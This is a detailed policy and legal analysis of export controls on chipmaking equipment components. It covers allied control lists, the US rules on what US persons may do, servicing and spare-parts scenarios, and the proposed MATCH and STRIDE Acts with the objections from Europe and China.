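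All four countries control valves mainly by size and material, with limits similar to those in the American entries 2B350 and 2A226. A valve wider than about a centimetre can therefore need a licence if it has a fluoropolymer lining, and aluminium and nickel valves with bellows seals need a separate check. A valve's switching speed can help put an etch tool on the control list, but speed alone doesn't put the valve itself on the list.

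Whether the generator is controlled depends on whether its maker designed it specifically for a listed machine. Its power and frequency alone are not enough. The nearest EU entry, 3A225, covers frequency changers that can drive motors such as those in uranium centrifuges, but it requires a multiphase output, which an ordinary plasma generator doesn't have.

The deposition tool in the last row might deposit an insulating film with plasma and harden it with ultraviolet light. The Dutch list covers such a tool if, among other conditions, it keeps the wafer below 500°C and the film has a dielectric constant below 3.0. Japan's list has a similar entry. A German company would not need a licence to sell the Chinese toolmaker a generator made only for such a tool, but a Dutch competitor would.

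The entries describe types of machine, wherever they are made, so a Chinese tool with the listed features also counts. If a Japanese company designs a valve with a Chinese toolmaker for that toolmaker's most advanced machine, the valve may have no other use, in which case exporting it needs METI's permission. Selling the toolmaker a valve from the catalogue for the same machine needs no permission. Chinese toolmakers can therefore avoid the controls by designing their machines around standard parts, which is a weakness if the aim is to slow them.

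### Why these governments have narrower powers

Japanese and European controls apply mainly to goods leaving Japan or Europe. If a German company sells a standard generator to a distributor in Malaysia, no general German rule covers its re-export to China. Germany also has no counterpart to the foreign direct product rules for machines that contain German parts. BAFA can ask a foreign buyer to promise not to resell goods without approval, but only if the export from Germany required a licence.

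None of these countries has an equivalent of the Entity List that covers almost all goods for a civilian buyer. The EU can ban sales to a Chinese company through sanctions, as it has done over support for Russia's war in Ukraine, but every member state has to agree. Switzerland can adopt sanctions from the United Nations or its main trading partners. Governments normally use sanctions to respond to a war or a serious breach of international law, not to hold back a company that makes chipmaking equipment.

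Multilateral lists are also slow to change. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia, and needs consensus to add an item. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter for CSIS, a Washington research institute, goes further and states that Japan and the Netherlands cannot control goods that aren't already under Wassenaar controls.

The official texts contradict this. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) says the ministry was adding the 23 items to complement Wassenaar and in view of other countries' controls. The Dutch order expressly covered equipment missing from the EU list. Both governments acted through ministerial orders, and Japan's took effect two months after publication.

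CSIS's argument about enforcement is better supported. EU members keep their own licensing authorities, and the EU has no agency like BIS to keep their decisions consistent. Japan and the Netherlands can add a machine to their lists fairly quickly, but they would probably need new legislation to control foreign-made goods or block a civilian buyer. They also have to justify each control on security grounds. The Dutch argument about military chips works well for an advanced lithography machine that few companies can make, but it would be much harder to use for a standard valve with thousands of ordinary customers.

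### Changes and talks in 2026

The changes to Japan's control list that took effect on 14 February 2026 affect goods such as metal powders, lasers and submersibles. METI's briefing on the changes, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), includes no amendment to the entry for chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands adjusted its general licences in March because some goods had moved to the EU list (Staatscourant, 2026).

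In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and artificial intelligence. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed the declaration while lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to match US controls. In November, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reported that the Dutch government wants export control to remain a national decision and prefers case-by-case licensing.

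None of these steps created a common control on subsystems. To agree on one, the governments would first have to decide which valves and generators to list, and by what specifications. Japan would also have to set aside its exclusion for parts with other uses, or give those parts their own entries, as it already does for valves that could help make chemical weapons.

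## Limits on US persons: support, servicing and spare parts

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons do, so it can apply even when all the goods are foreign. For example, an American company can need a US licence to arrange delivery of a standard Swiss vacuum valve to an advanced Chinese chip factory, even though the valve needs no Swiss licence and may not be subject to the EAR.

An American company's foreign branches count as US persons too, according to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). A Japanese engineer visiting a customer in California is a US person until they leave the country. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American toolmaker is organised under Malaysian law, so it isn't a US person, but its American parent and any American managers are.

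### A weapons rule applied to chips

Section 744.6 is mainly about weapons. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control what US persons do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, foreign military intelligence and a few related subjects. US persons may not "support" these activities without a licence. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*, the detailed definition of support dates from March 2021. It covers:

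- shipping or transmitting a foreign item from one foreign country to another
- transferring such an item within a country
- facilitating either of these
- performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may help.

The statute's list doesn't mention chipmaking. BIS has the power to inform US persons that an activity "could involve" support for weapons, and in October 2022 it extended the section to chips by issuing such a notice to the whole public. BIS argued that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so an American who helps a chip factory often can't tell where the chips will end up. It added that advanced chips help simulate missiles and nuclear explosions.

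One commenter objected that no US ally had told its citizens that helping to make advanced chips could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. BIS responded by relaxing the rule for people who work for companies in partner countries, but it didn't defend the link to weapons in that reply. The link is plausible for a factory that makes the fastest processors, but much weaker for one that makes phone storage chips, which can also count as advanced-node chips.

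### The three prohibitions on chipmaking

The table shows the three prohibitions as of August 2026, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, an online copy of the regulations. All three concern items not subject to the EAR that are going to, or already in, Macau or a D:5 country. A "Chinese company" here is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places.

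| Where the item is going | Foreign items covered | Licence to authorise or make the delivery? | Licence to service the item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's factory known to make advanced-node chips | Anything that will help develop or produce chips there | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company's chip factory, if the US person doesn't know whether it makes advanced-node chips | Items that fit an entry in product groups B to E of Category 3 | Yes | Yes |
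| Anyone | The more sensitive tools in 3B001, one group in 3B002, and related software and technology | Yes | Only at a factory making advanced-node chips |

Because of the headquarters test, a South Korean company's factory in China is outside the first two prohibitions. Section 744.23 still restricts shipments to that factory if the goods are subject to the EAR.

Support has a much narrower meaning here than in the weapons provisions. The three prohibitions apply only to people and companies that authorise a delivery, carry it out or service the item. They therefore don't seem to cover an American who develops etch recipes at an advanced Chinese factory but neither approves deliveries nor services equipment. That person would still need a licence to pass on know-how that is subject to the EAR.

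BIS also excludes clerical work from the limits, such as arranging transport or preparing invoices for a sale that someone else has approved. The position of senior managers is less clear. BIS told a commenter that "management oversight" would need a licence if it involved decisions to make restricted shipments. An executive who knew nothing about a shipment might not be liable, but a company can break the rules by withholding information from its executives to avoid a licence requirement. BIS suggests that US persons at multinational companies may have to stay out of restricted transactions.

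No licence exceptions are available. BIS reviews licence applications for these destinations with a presumption of denial, but it decides case by case if an item outside the prohibitions performs the same function.

### The withdrawals of October 2022

BIS released the original rule on 7 October 2022, and the limits on US persons took effect on 12 October. By then an internal ASML e-mail was circulating on social media. EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver* quotes its instruction that US employees refrain from "servicing, shipping or providing support to any customers in China". The instruction also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. ASML's head of corporate communications, Monique Mols, confirmed the e-mail was genuine and told Koc (2022), a Bloomberg reporter, that the company was "taking precautionary measures"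 while it assessed the rule.

ASML's ban covered every Chinese customer, including factories that made only older chips. The ban was cautious but understandable, because the rule also applied when a US person didn't know what kind of chips a factory made. ASML said it was still working out which factories the rule affected.

On 19 October, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had pulled employees out of China's top memory chipmaker. The same day, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, estimated that the total indirect effect of the US measures would be about 5 per cent of the company's order backlog. Applied Materials said the restrictions would prevent roughly $400 million of sales in the fourth quarter, according to Whalen's Washington Post article, *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite*. Both figures cover the US measures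 as a whole, so neither gives the cost of the limits on US persons alone. The American toolmakers had another reason to leave, since the same rule restricted the supply of American parts to advanced factories.

On 28 October, 16 days after the limits took effect, BIS published answers to common questions. It explained that the chip prohibitions covered only authorising, delivering and servicing, and that clerical staff could carry on working. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* remarked that this "would have been a nice thing to know" when BIS released the rule. The complaint is fair, because companies had already withdrawn staff by then. In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the US chip industry, called the October controls as a whole "novel and complex unilateral" measures (SIA (2023)).

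### Later changes

In October 2023 BIS merged nine overlapping prohibitions into the current three and clarified that servicing includes installation. It also stopped applying the third prohibition to servicing at factories that make only older chips, so American engineers can install and repair even the most advanced foreign tools at those factories. The proposed MATCH Act includes a wider servicing ban.

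The most important change was an exclusion for individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6. The three prohibitions no longer apply to them unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in their employer. BIS wanted to remove a reason for companies in partner countries to avoid employing Americans. But BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirms that the exclusion doesn't protect American companies. Lam Research, for example, still has a duty to get a licence under these prohibitions, even though its employees have no personal duty to get one.

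BIS (2024) then matched the equipment in the third prohibition to its revised list of the most sensitive tools. The prohibition therefore no longer covers the tools that BIS moved to 3B993, such as those that etch deep, narrow holes. It no longer stops an American company from delivering a foreign tool of this kind to a Chinese factory that makes only older chips. The revised list includes other tools, such as some that etch the holes for vertical connections through a chip.

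The same December 2024 rule also removed much of the third prohibition's practical effect, because almost any advanced tool containing a chip is now presumably subject to the EAR and therefore outside the prohibition. The prohibition now applies mainly to foreign software and know-how, and to parts with no connection to US technology.

These rules can treat a component with less American technology more strictly than one with more, which BIS can hardly have intended. Suppose an American company's German branch makes two components that are used only in a 3B001 etch tool. One contains a chip made with American machines, and the other has no connection to US technology. The branch sells both to a Chinese factory that isn't on the Entity List and makes only older chips. The component with the chip is subject to the EAR, but BIS excuses exporters in Germany from the licence requirement. The other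 component is not subject to the EAR, so the third prohibition applies and the American company needs a licence, assuming that the prohibition covers components as well as whole tools.

### A US engineer at a Swiss valve maker

Suppose an American citizen works as an engineer for a Swiss valve maker and approves the sale of a standard valve to an advanced factory owned by a Chinese company. The valve falls under 2B999, ships from Switzerland and isn't subject to the EAR. Approving the sale is an activity in the first prohibition, but the engineer doesn't need a licence because the employer is Swiss. Under the October 2022 text, the engineer would have needed one.

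The exclusion would no longer apply if a Chinese company bought a majority of the valve maker. It also wouldn't cover a sale authorised by the valve maker's subsidiary in Texas, because the subsidiary is itself a US person. It doesn't extend to the older provisions on weapons and military intelligence. If the engineer knew that the valve was for a Chinese military-intelligence organisation, the broad definition of support would apply, whoever the employer was.

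Section 744.6 does not generally prohibit US persons from supporting Chinese toolmakers. Its first two prohibitions concern factories that make chips, and whether the third applies depends on the item. A US person therefore needs no licence under this section to help a Chinese toolmaker choose between two standard Swiss valves, even as a freelancer paid by the toolmaker.

BIS has more or less confirmed this. A commenter asked whether a customer's written promise not to use goods for building chipmaking equipment in China would satisfy section 744.6. BIS replied that the section's chip provisions contained no such control, and assumed the commenter meant section 744.23. In the same document, though, BIS said that one of its aims was to regulate US persons who support toolmaking in countries of concern, which the prohibitions only partly do.

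The freelance engineer would need a licence under the third prohibition to send the toolmaker unpublished Swiss designs for a listed 3B001 etch chamber, because the designs are controlled technology. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. If the engineer sent the designs on behalf of the Swiss employer, the exclusion for individuals would apply.

The first prohibition probably also applies if the freelancer arranges delivery of a foreign valve to the toolmaker, knowing that it will go into a machine for an advanced chip factory. The valve will help produce chips at that factory, even though the toolmaker receives it first. BIS takes this approach to indirect supply under section 744.23, but it hasn't said as clearly that the same approach applies here.

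If the engineer learned controlled production methods at a company in California, passing them on can require a licence under the rules for goods and technology, regardless of what section 744.6 allows. BIS has also warned that it could put foreign companies, such as the Swiss employer, on the Entity List if they direct American staff to help Chinese toolmakers, even where section 744.23 does not cover the shipment.

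### Spare parts and repairs

An American toolmaker has less freedom than the Swiss company. Suppose one of its etch tools at an advanced Chinese-owned factory needs a new valve, and the toolmaker has a suitable Japanese one in Singapore that isn't subject to the EAR. The toolmaker needs a US licence to send it, because the first prohibition covers any foreign item for such a factory and companies don't get the exclusion. A Japanese toolmaker could send the same valve from Singapore without a US licence.

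The American company might leave the decision to its Singapore subsidiary. If the subsidiary is organised under Singapore law, it isn't a US person, and the exclusion protects its American managers individually. As the section is worded, the subsidiary can send the valve without a licence as long as the parent neither authorises nor carries out the delivery. This may be hard to arrange in practice, because a standing instruction from headquarters to keep the customer supplied could well count as authorisation.

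The toolmaker might also argue that a spare part is for repair, not "production", but it would be unwise to rely on that argument for an advanced chip factory. BIS did write in 2023 that an EAR99 part going into a finished item for repair "does not meet" the production or development criteria, but it was answering a question about building machines. Two months earlier, BIS had said that the controls on advanced chip factories could still apply to replacement parts for tools already in use.

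If the factory is known to make only older chips, the American company can supply the Japanese valve and send an engineer to fit it. But if the repair needs a foreign component that falls under the third prohibition, the company could need a licence to deliver that component but not to service the tool.

The last case is a Japanese engineer in Osaka who connects remotely to a Japanese etch tool in an advanced Chinese factory and finds that the tool's generator is failing. If the engineer works for the Japanese toolmaker, section 744.6 doesn't apply, because neither the engineer nor the company is a US person. If the employer is an American company's Japanese subsidiary, the section still doesn't apply unless the parent itself provides the service, for example under its own maintenance contract with the factory.

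The engineer can receive error logs from the factory without exporting anything to China, but sending back repair instructions can be an export. BIS says that even EAR99 know-how for maintenance or repair needs a licence if it is subject to the EAR and will help an advanced factory make chips. A diagnosis that relies on an American fault-finding manual could therefore need a licence even if it involves no US person and no American part. The same rule matters for American-made tools, because the servicing prohibitions in section 744.6 cover only tools that are not subject to the EAR.

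If the engineer did the same work from a hotel in San Francisco, the exclusion would still apply, because the employer is Japanese. But repair instructions sent from there would be an export from the United States, and the Japanese toolmaker could need a licence for them even if its staff in Osaka had written them.

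## The MATCH Act and the proposal to extend US reach over components

The hypothetical Japanese toolmaker needs no US licence to ship a 3B001 etch tool from Osaka to an unlisted Chinese factory that makes older chips, and it can send a Japanese engineer to repair the tool there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a bill before Congress known as the MATCH Act, would stop both the shipment and the repair unless Japan restricted them first. The US government would ask allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment and would extend US law to their exports if they didn't.

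Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Eleven days later, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, *S. 4281* (2026).

### Components as covered equipment

The introduced bill's definition of "covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment" includes "a component therefor", so a generator or a vacuum valve can be covered equipment in its own right. To qualify, the component must be an "applicable item", which roughly means that US law reaches or could reach it. BIS and the State Department must also determine that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other Country Group D:5 country that the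 State Department designates.

This test differs greatly from the one that decides a part's ECCN. Under the "specially designed" definition, a generator can become EAR99 because the same model also powers a machine that coats window glass. The bill doesn't mention other uses, so if Chinese companies can't make a comparable generator in volume, the generator could be covered even though it also powers glass coaters. A standard stainless-steel valve that Chinese companies already make well would not be covered.

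The bill covers some goods without such a finding, including all chipmaking equipment that already needs a US licence for China and all immersion lithography machines, whatever their performance. It also presumes that equipment and components in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 are covered, but the agencies can remove individual items. The inclusion of 3B993 matters for etch tools because a Japanese 3B993 tool is currently outside the EAR if it goes to an unlisted factory making older chips and has no more than 25 per cent controlled US content.

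### Applicable items

The bill defines an applicable item as anything that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. It then gives three examples of foreign-made goods:

- direct products of technology or software subject to the EAR, and goods from plants that depend on such products
- goods with more than zero per cent controlled US content
- goods containing chips that someone presumptively designed or produced with technology, software or equipment subject to the EAR.

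The last two resemble the zero de minimis thresholds and the chip presumption that BIS already uses, but BIS applies those only to listed kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the bill has no such limit. The German EAR99 generator with fifty chips would be an applicable item, although a German company can now sell it to a Footnote 5 entity without coming under the December 2024 rules. The Swiss 2B999 valve would also be an applicable item, as would something unrelated to chipmaking, such as the factory's coffee machine, if it contained a chip.

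The bill's wording on chips is also broader than BIS's. An exporter can in principle rebut Red Flag 26, but the bill requires only that the chip be "presumptively" of the relevant kind. The bill also covers chips designed with US software, while BIS's contents test depends on how a plant made them. American companies dominate the market for chip design software, so the bill could still cover a chip from a plant with no American machines.

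The phrase "can be made subject to" is nearly circular, because it makes the bill's scope depend on how much jurisdiction the United States could claim. In practice, it stops an ally from arguing that a part is irrelevant because BIS hasn't regulated it yet.

### Chinese toolmakers as covered facilities

The bill restricts covered equipment throughout China, but it restricts every applicable item for "covered facilities". These include advanced-node chip factories in countries of concern, except existing ones that a foreign company still owns and operates. They also include any facility of a Chinese producer or developer of chipmaking equipment, whatever chips its customers make.

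Subsystem suppliers can currently sell EAR99 American parts and standard foreign valves to an unlisted Chinese toolmaker without a licence. The bill would restrict sales of nearly all such parts, from every supplier country. Its opening findings name AMEC, which BIS did not add to the Entity List in December 2024, as one of the companies warranting "comprehensive export controls".

The definition also covers any facility that a Chinese toolmaker has ever owned, and any facility of a company that has a joint development or research agreement with one. This part of the definition doesn't require the facility to be in China. Read literally, it means that if a Swiss valve maker designed a valve jointly with AMEC, its plant in Switzerland would become a covered facility, and a Japanese supplier could no longer send it circuit boards. Congress is very unlikely to have intended this, and the committee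 later removed the words.

### The deadline for allies

The agencies would have 60 days from enactment to list the covered equipment and facilities. By day 150, they would have to certify to Congress that every "allied supplier country" had adopted two sets of controls, or name the countries that hadn't. The first set would stop covered equipment from going anywhere in a country of concern, except to existing foreign-owned chip factories. The second would require a licence to send any applicable item to a covered facility or service one there, with a policy of denying the licences.

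An allied supplier country is one that makes covered equipment. Covered equipment includes components, so Switzerland could qualify because of its valves or matching networks, even if it makes no etch tools.

Japan and the Netherlands could probably add machines to their control lists within 150 days. The controls on covered facilities would be much harder to adopt. These countries and Germany would probably need new legislation to block nearly all goods going to a civilian toolmaker, and few parliaments pass a contested trade law in five months. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies taking "concrete, verifiable steps". Even so, the fallback would probably apply to several countries unless the agencies accepted weaker controls as having "the same practical effect".

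### The generator under the fallback

If a country misses the deadline, the bill requires the agencies to apply US controls to covered equipment and components exported from that country. The agencies can do this by establishing jurisdiction over the foreign goods themselves, by "restricting the end-uses of essential components" already under US jurisdiction, or by both methods.

The second method would work on the American generator rather than on the Japanese tool. Suppose the tool falls under 3B993, contains $300,000 of American generators and matching networks, and is going to an unlisted factory that makes older chips. Suppose also that Japan has missed the deadline. The restriction could operate as follows:

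1. BIS writes a rule that requires a licence for a generator if the seller knows it will go into a covered etch tool for China, and states that it will refuse such licences.
2. The American supplier asks the Japanese toolmaker where its tools are going. It can ship generators for tools bound for South Korea, but not for tools bound for China.
3. The toolmaker may already have American generators in its warehouse in Japan. They remain subject to the EAR as US-origin goods, so BIS can apply the same restriction to them.
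4. The toolmaker builds its Chinese customer's tool with other generators or cancels the sale.

The de minimis rule wouldn't help the toolmaker, because it applies to the finished tool and this restriction would apply before the generator was installed. Classifying the generator as EAR99 wouldn't help either.

BIS already uses the same technique under section 744.23 to restrict indirect supply to Chinese toolmakers. The fallback would apply it to machines that allies build in their own countries.

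The obvious weakness of this approach is that the toolmaker could order generators from Trumpf in Germany. The agencies would then have to rely on German controls or claim jurisdiction over the German generator because of the chips in it. A sudden restriction could still stop sales for a while, because the toolmaker would have to redesign the tool around another generator and test the process again. The bill doesn't define "essential", which almost certainly covers a generator but might also cover a rubber seal.

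For a 3B001 tool the agencies would have an easier route, because BIS would only have to withdraw Japan's exclusion from the existing licence requirement.

### Changes in committee and in June

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports it. By then Baumgartner had rewritten it in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June he proposed adding another version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to the annual defence bill.

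| | Introduced bill, April | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for covering a component | No country of concern matches the global market leader | Same | No country of concern matches US and allied products |
| Components covered from the start | Those in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless the agencies exempt them | Those in 3B001 and 3B002, and others that already face a presumption of denial | Those in 3B001 and 3B002 |
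| Subsystems named for review | None | Chucks, light sources, certain generators and matching networks, optics, lasers | Same as the substitute |
| Chinese toolmakers | Producers, developers and many of their partners | Producers | Producers |
| Policy on licences for goods | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required | Licence required |
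| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

The substitute is less strict in most respects but more specific about subsystems. The agencies would have to assess whether parts "such as electrostatic chucks" and "certain radio frequency power generators" warrant export controls. If they left out a named part, they would have to give Congress their analysis and certify that the government had no information indicating that the part qualified. An official may find it hard to certify that about a generator that Chinese toolmakers still import. The list omits vacuum valves, pumps and flow controllers, though "such as" allows the agencies to add them.

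One clause in the substitute could have covered far more. It includes "subsystems, parts, and components" that "are incorporated into the semiconductor manufacturing equipment that" "require" a licence, with a presumption of denial, from the United States or an ally. The plural verb suggests that the parts themselves must need the licence, but a company would not want to risk a shipment on that reading. If the requirement refers to the equipment instead, every screw in a restricted tool is covered. The June amendment drops the clause.

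The bill as introduced compares China's products with those of the market leader "as of the date of the enactment". The later versions drop that date and require the review to be repeated every year, so a component could come off the list once Chinese companies caught up. The June version also requires the agencies to consult allies when drawing up the list.

All three versions define servicing identically, and much more broadly than the current limits on US persons. The definition includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and passing on "industry best practices for maintenance". It would cover an engineer in Osaka who reads error logs from a Japanese tool in an advanced Chinese factory and identifies a failing generator, even though the engineer and the employer are both Japanese. Under the introduced bill, the United States would refuse a licence for this work. The later versions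 would only require a licence, but one of their reporting clauses requires servicing applications to face "the same standard", which might restore the presumption of denial.

The later versions also give the agencies more tools for the fallback. They mention removing the licence exemptions that allied countries now have and "clarifying" General Prohibition 10. This existing rule forbids anyone to service or otherwise deal with an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS could use it against a foreign engineer who repairs a machine that the factory obtained unlawfully. BIS would also have to write to the heads of foreign equipment and component companies to explain the new controls and penalties.

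A rule of construction in both later versions provides that nothing in the act directs the agencies to impose unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack "the same practical effect". Its most likely purpose is to protect American companies from restrictions that don't apply to their foreign competitors. The rule seems to conflict with the fallback, which is itself a set of unilateral controls, but the two are consistent if the fallback is meant to put foreign exporters under the same restrictions as American ones.

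### The text in the final defence bill

The MATCH Act's supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress almost always passes that annual defence bill. In July the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) said the Senate's main package of amendments would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. American Compass described the Senate version as stronger than the one the House committee had approved. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the final bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

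On 8 December, House leaders released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes a version of the MATCH Act. The Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quoted no clause from it but cited Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, who said that negotiators had softened the original. The act would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of "several critical advanced tools" that companies can now send to China.

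That description fits the fallback better than it fits the rest of the introduced bill. A ban on using US technology in a foreign tool would restrict what goes into the tool, as an end-use restriction on the American generator would. But the description mentions only "several" tools, far fewer than 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 cover. McGuire's comments concern complete tools, so they don't settle whether a German generator shipped alone, or a repair by a Japanese engineer, would need a US licence. As of 8 December, the House had not voted on the bill but could do so that week. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it.

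### The STRIDE Act

A less confrontational bill, the STRIDE Act, relies on diplomacy. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who also co-sponsored the MATCH Act, leads it in the House. According to *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, a national security advocacy group, the bill directs the secretary of state to seek agreement with allies on export controls across the whole chip supply chain, including manufacturing equipment, design tools, transfers of intellectual property and technical assistance. The secretary would report to Congress every quarter.

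The breadth of that mandate is useful for subsystems because American diplomats could ask Switzerland to control a particular kind of matching network, or ask Japan to drop its exclusion for parts with other uses. The summary describes no deadline for allies and no new US jurisdiction over their goods, so a government that refused would face only more requests. The STRIDE Act is not among the three chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe in the final defence bill.

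### The sponsors' case

The sponsors' main argument is fairness between companies. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) says that adversaries shouldn't be able to buy from American partners the "chokepoint" equipment that they can't build themselves. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) adds that the bill would close loopholes for servicing and for particular buyers. *STATEMENT* (Vandenberg Coalition) objects that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools in China "that contain advanced American technology" while American toolmakers can't.

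Both allies control many of the same machines as the United States, but they don't match US restrictions on buyers and servicing. The coalition therefore overstates the gap when it says that the allies have no matching restrictions.

The best jurisdictional argument for the bill is that the United States plainly has authority over a generator leaving an American factory, and may block its export if the buyer will use it in a way that harms American security. This does not amount to governing Japan, because a Japanese toolmaker can still sell anything it likes to China if it builds the machine without American help. Germany relies on a similar idea when its export control agency, BAFA, asks foreign buyers for promises about resale. The bill also lets the agencies lift US controls on an ally's exports once that ally adopts equivalent ones, so the ally can keep control of its own licensing.

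This argument is convincing for American parts but much less so for a German generator with a Taiwanese chip, because no one in the United States is supplying anything in that case. And an ally that can keep control of its licensing only by adopting a presumption of denial would still process the applications but lose much of its say over which ones to approve.

### Objections from Europe and China

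In November, members of the Dutch parliament backed their government in rejecting the bill's extraterritorial reach, and some called for protective measures at European level, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report that cites DIGITIMES. The report puts China's share of ASML's sales this year at about 20 per cent. The dispute also concerns machines ASML has already delivered, because the proposal would affect support for equipment already in China, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) notes.

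Servicing gives the Dutch their strongest argument. Suppose a Dutch engineer at a Dutch company goes to China to repair a Dutch machine that was exported with a Dutch licence. If the United States can forbid the repair because the machine contains a chip, the Dutch licence is worth little, and Dutch voters have no say over the officials who overruled it. The American argument about refusing to supply doesn't apply here, because the machine's American parts left the United States legally years ago.

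Germany could object that its law doesn't readily permit what the bill demands. Its economy ministry can block the sale of an unlisted item only in response to a specific danger, and most of its control list comes from EU law, which Germany can't rewrite alone. The EU could add that trade between member states is an internal matter. The committee substitute names optics among the parts to review, and the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's lithography machines. Zeiss sends its lenses to the Netherlands, so if US law covered them because of a chip in a sensor or an American machine in the plant, Washington could end up regulating a shipment between two EU countries. Zeiss could fairly say that it didn't buy the lenses' essential technology from America or sell the lenses to China.

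European governments have made this kind of objection before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment they made with American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology don't keep an American nationality abroad. That September, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic instruments meant for the Soviet Union despite the US ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November. The EU has since adopted a blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with listed American laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The EU could add the MATCH Act to the list, but a toolmaker would then have to choose between breaking European law and losing its American suppliers.

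China's public objection is broader. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned in July of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The objection is strongest on the treatment of toolmakers. The bill would cut off every Chinese producer of chipmaking equipment, even one that sells only to factories making chips for washing machines, without requiring anyone to show a link to the military. It would do so by controlling sales between China and third countries.

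China is poorly placed to object to extraterritorial controls in principle. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. American officials protested, and China suspended the rule the following month. The episode still supports the European worry about where such claims lead. A Japanese etch tool contains magnets as well as chips, so if both countries had such laws, its maker could need permission from both Washington and Beijing to sell it to a factory in Germany.

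## Does restricting parts slow China's chipmaking?

Supporters of the MATCH Act believe that China can't build or run good chipmaking machines without foreign generators, chucks and optics. A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents on 20 November 2025. Witnesses blamed weak allied controls and staff shortages at BIS, among other things, for China's progress, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). The case for restricting parts rests on four premises:

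1. Chinese toolmakers and chip factories still depend on imported subsystems.
2. Chinese suppliers can't replace those subsystems soon.
3. Suppliers in other countries won't sell China what American suppliers no longer can.
4. The delay is worth the lost sales, and worth giving customers a reason to avoid American parts.

Most published figures count whole machines, so they are only indirect evidence about generators and valves.

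### How much China imports

McGuire (2025) wrote in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony for the hearing, that Chinese toolmakers have kept buying subsystems from companies in allied countries. McGuire named Japan and the United States as the two largest suppliers but gave no sales figures. Ball (2025) said in *Export Control Loopholes*, from the same hearing, that American and allied companies may sell China even some parts of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, though China can't buy the whole machines. Neither was a neutral observer, since McGuire worked on export controls in government and Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan.

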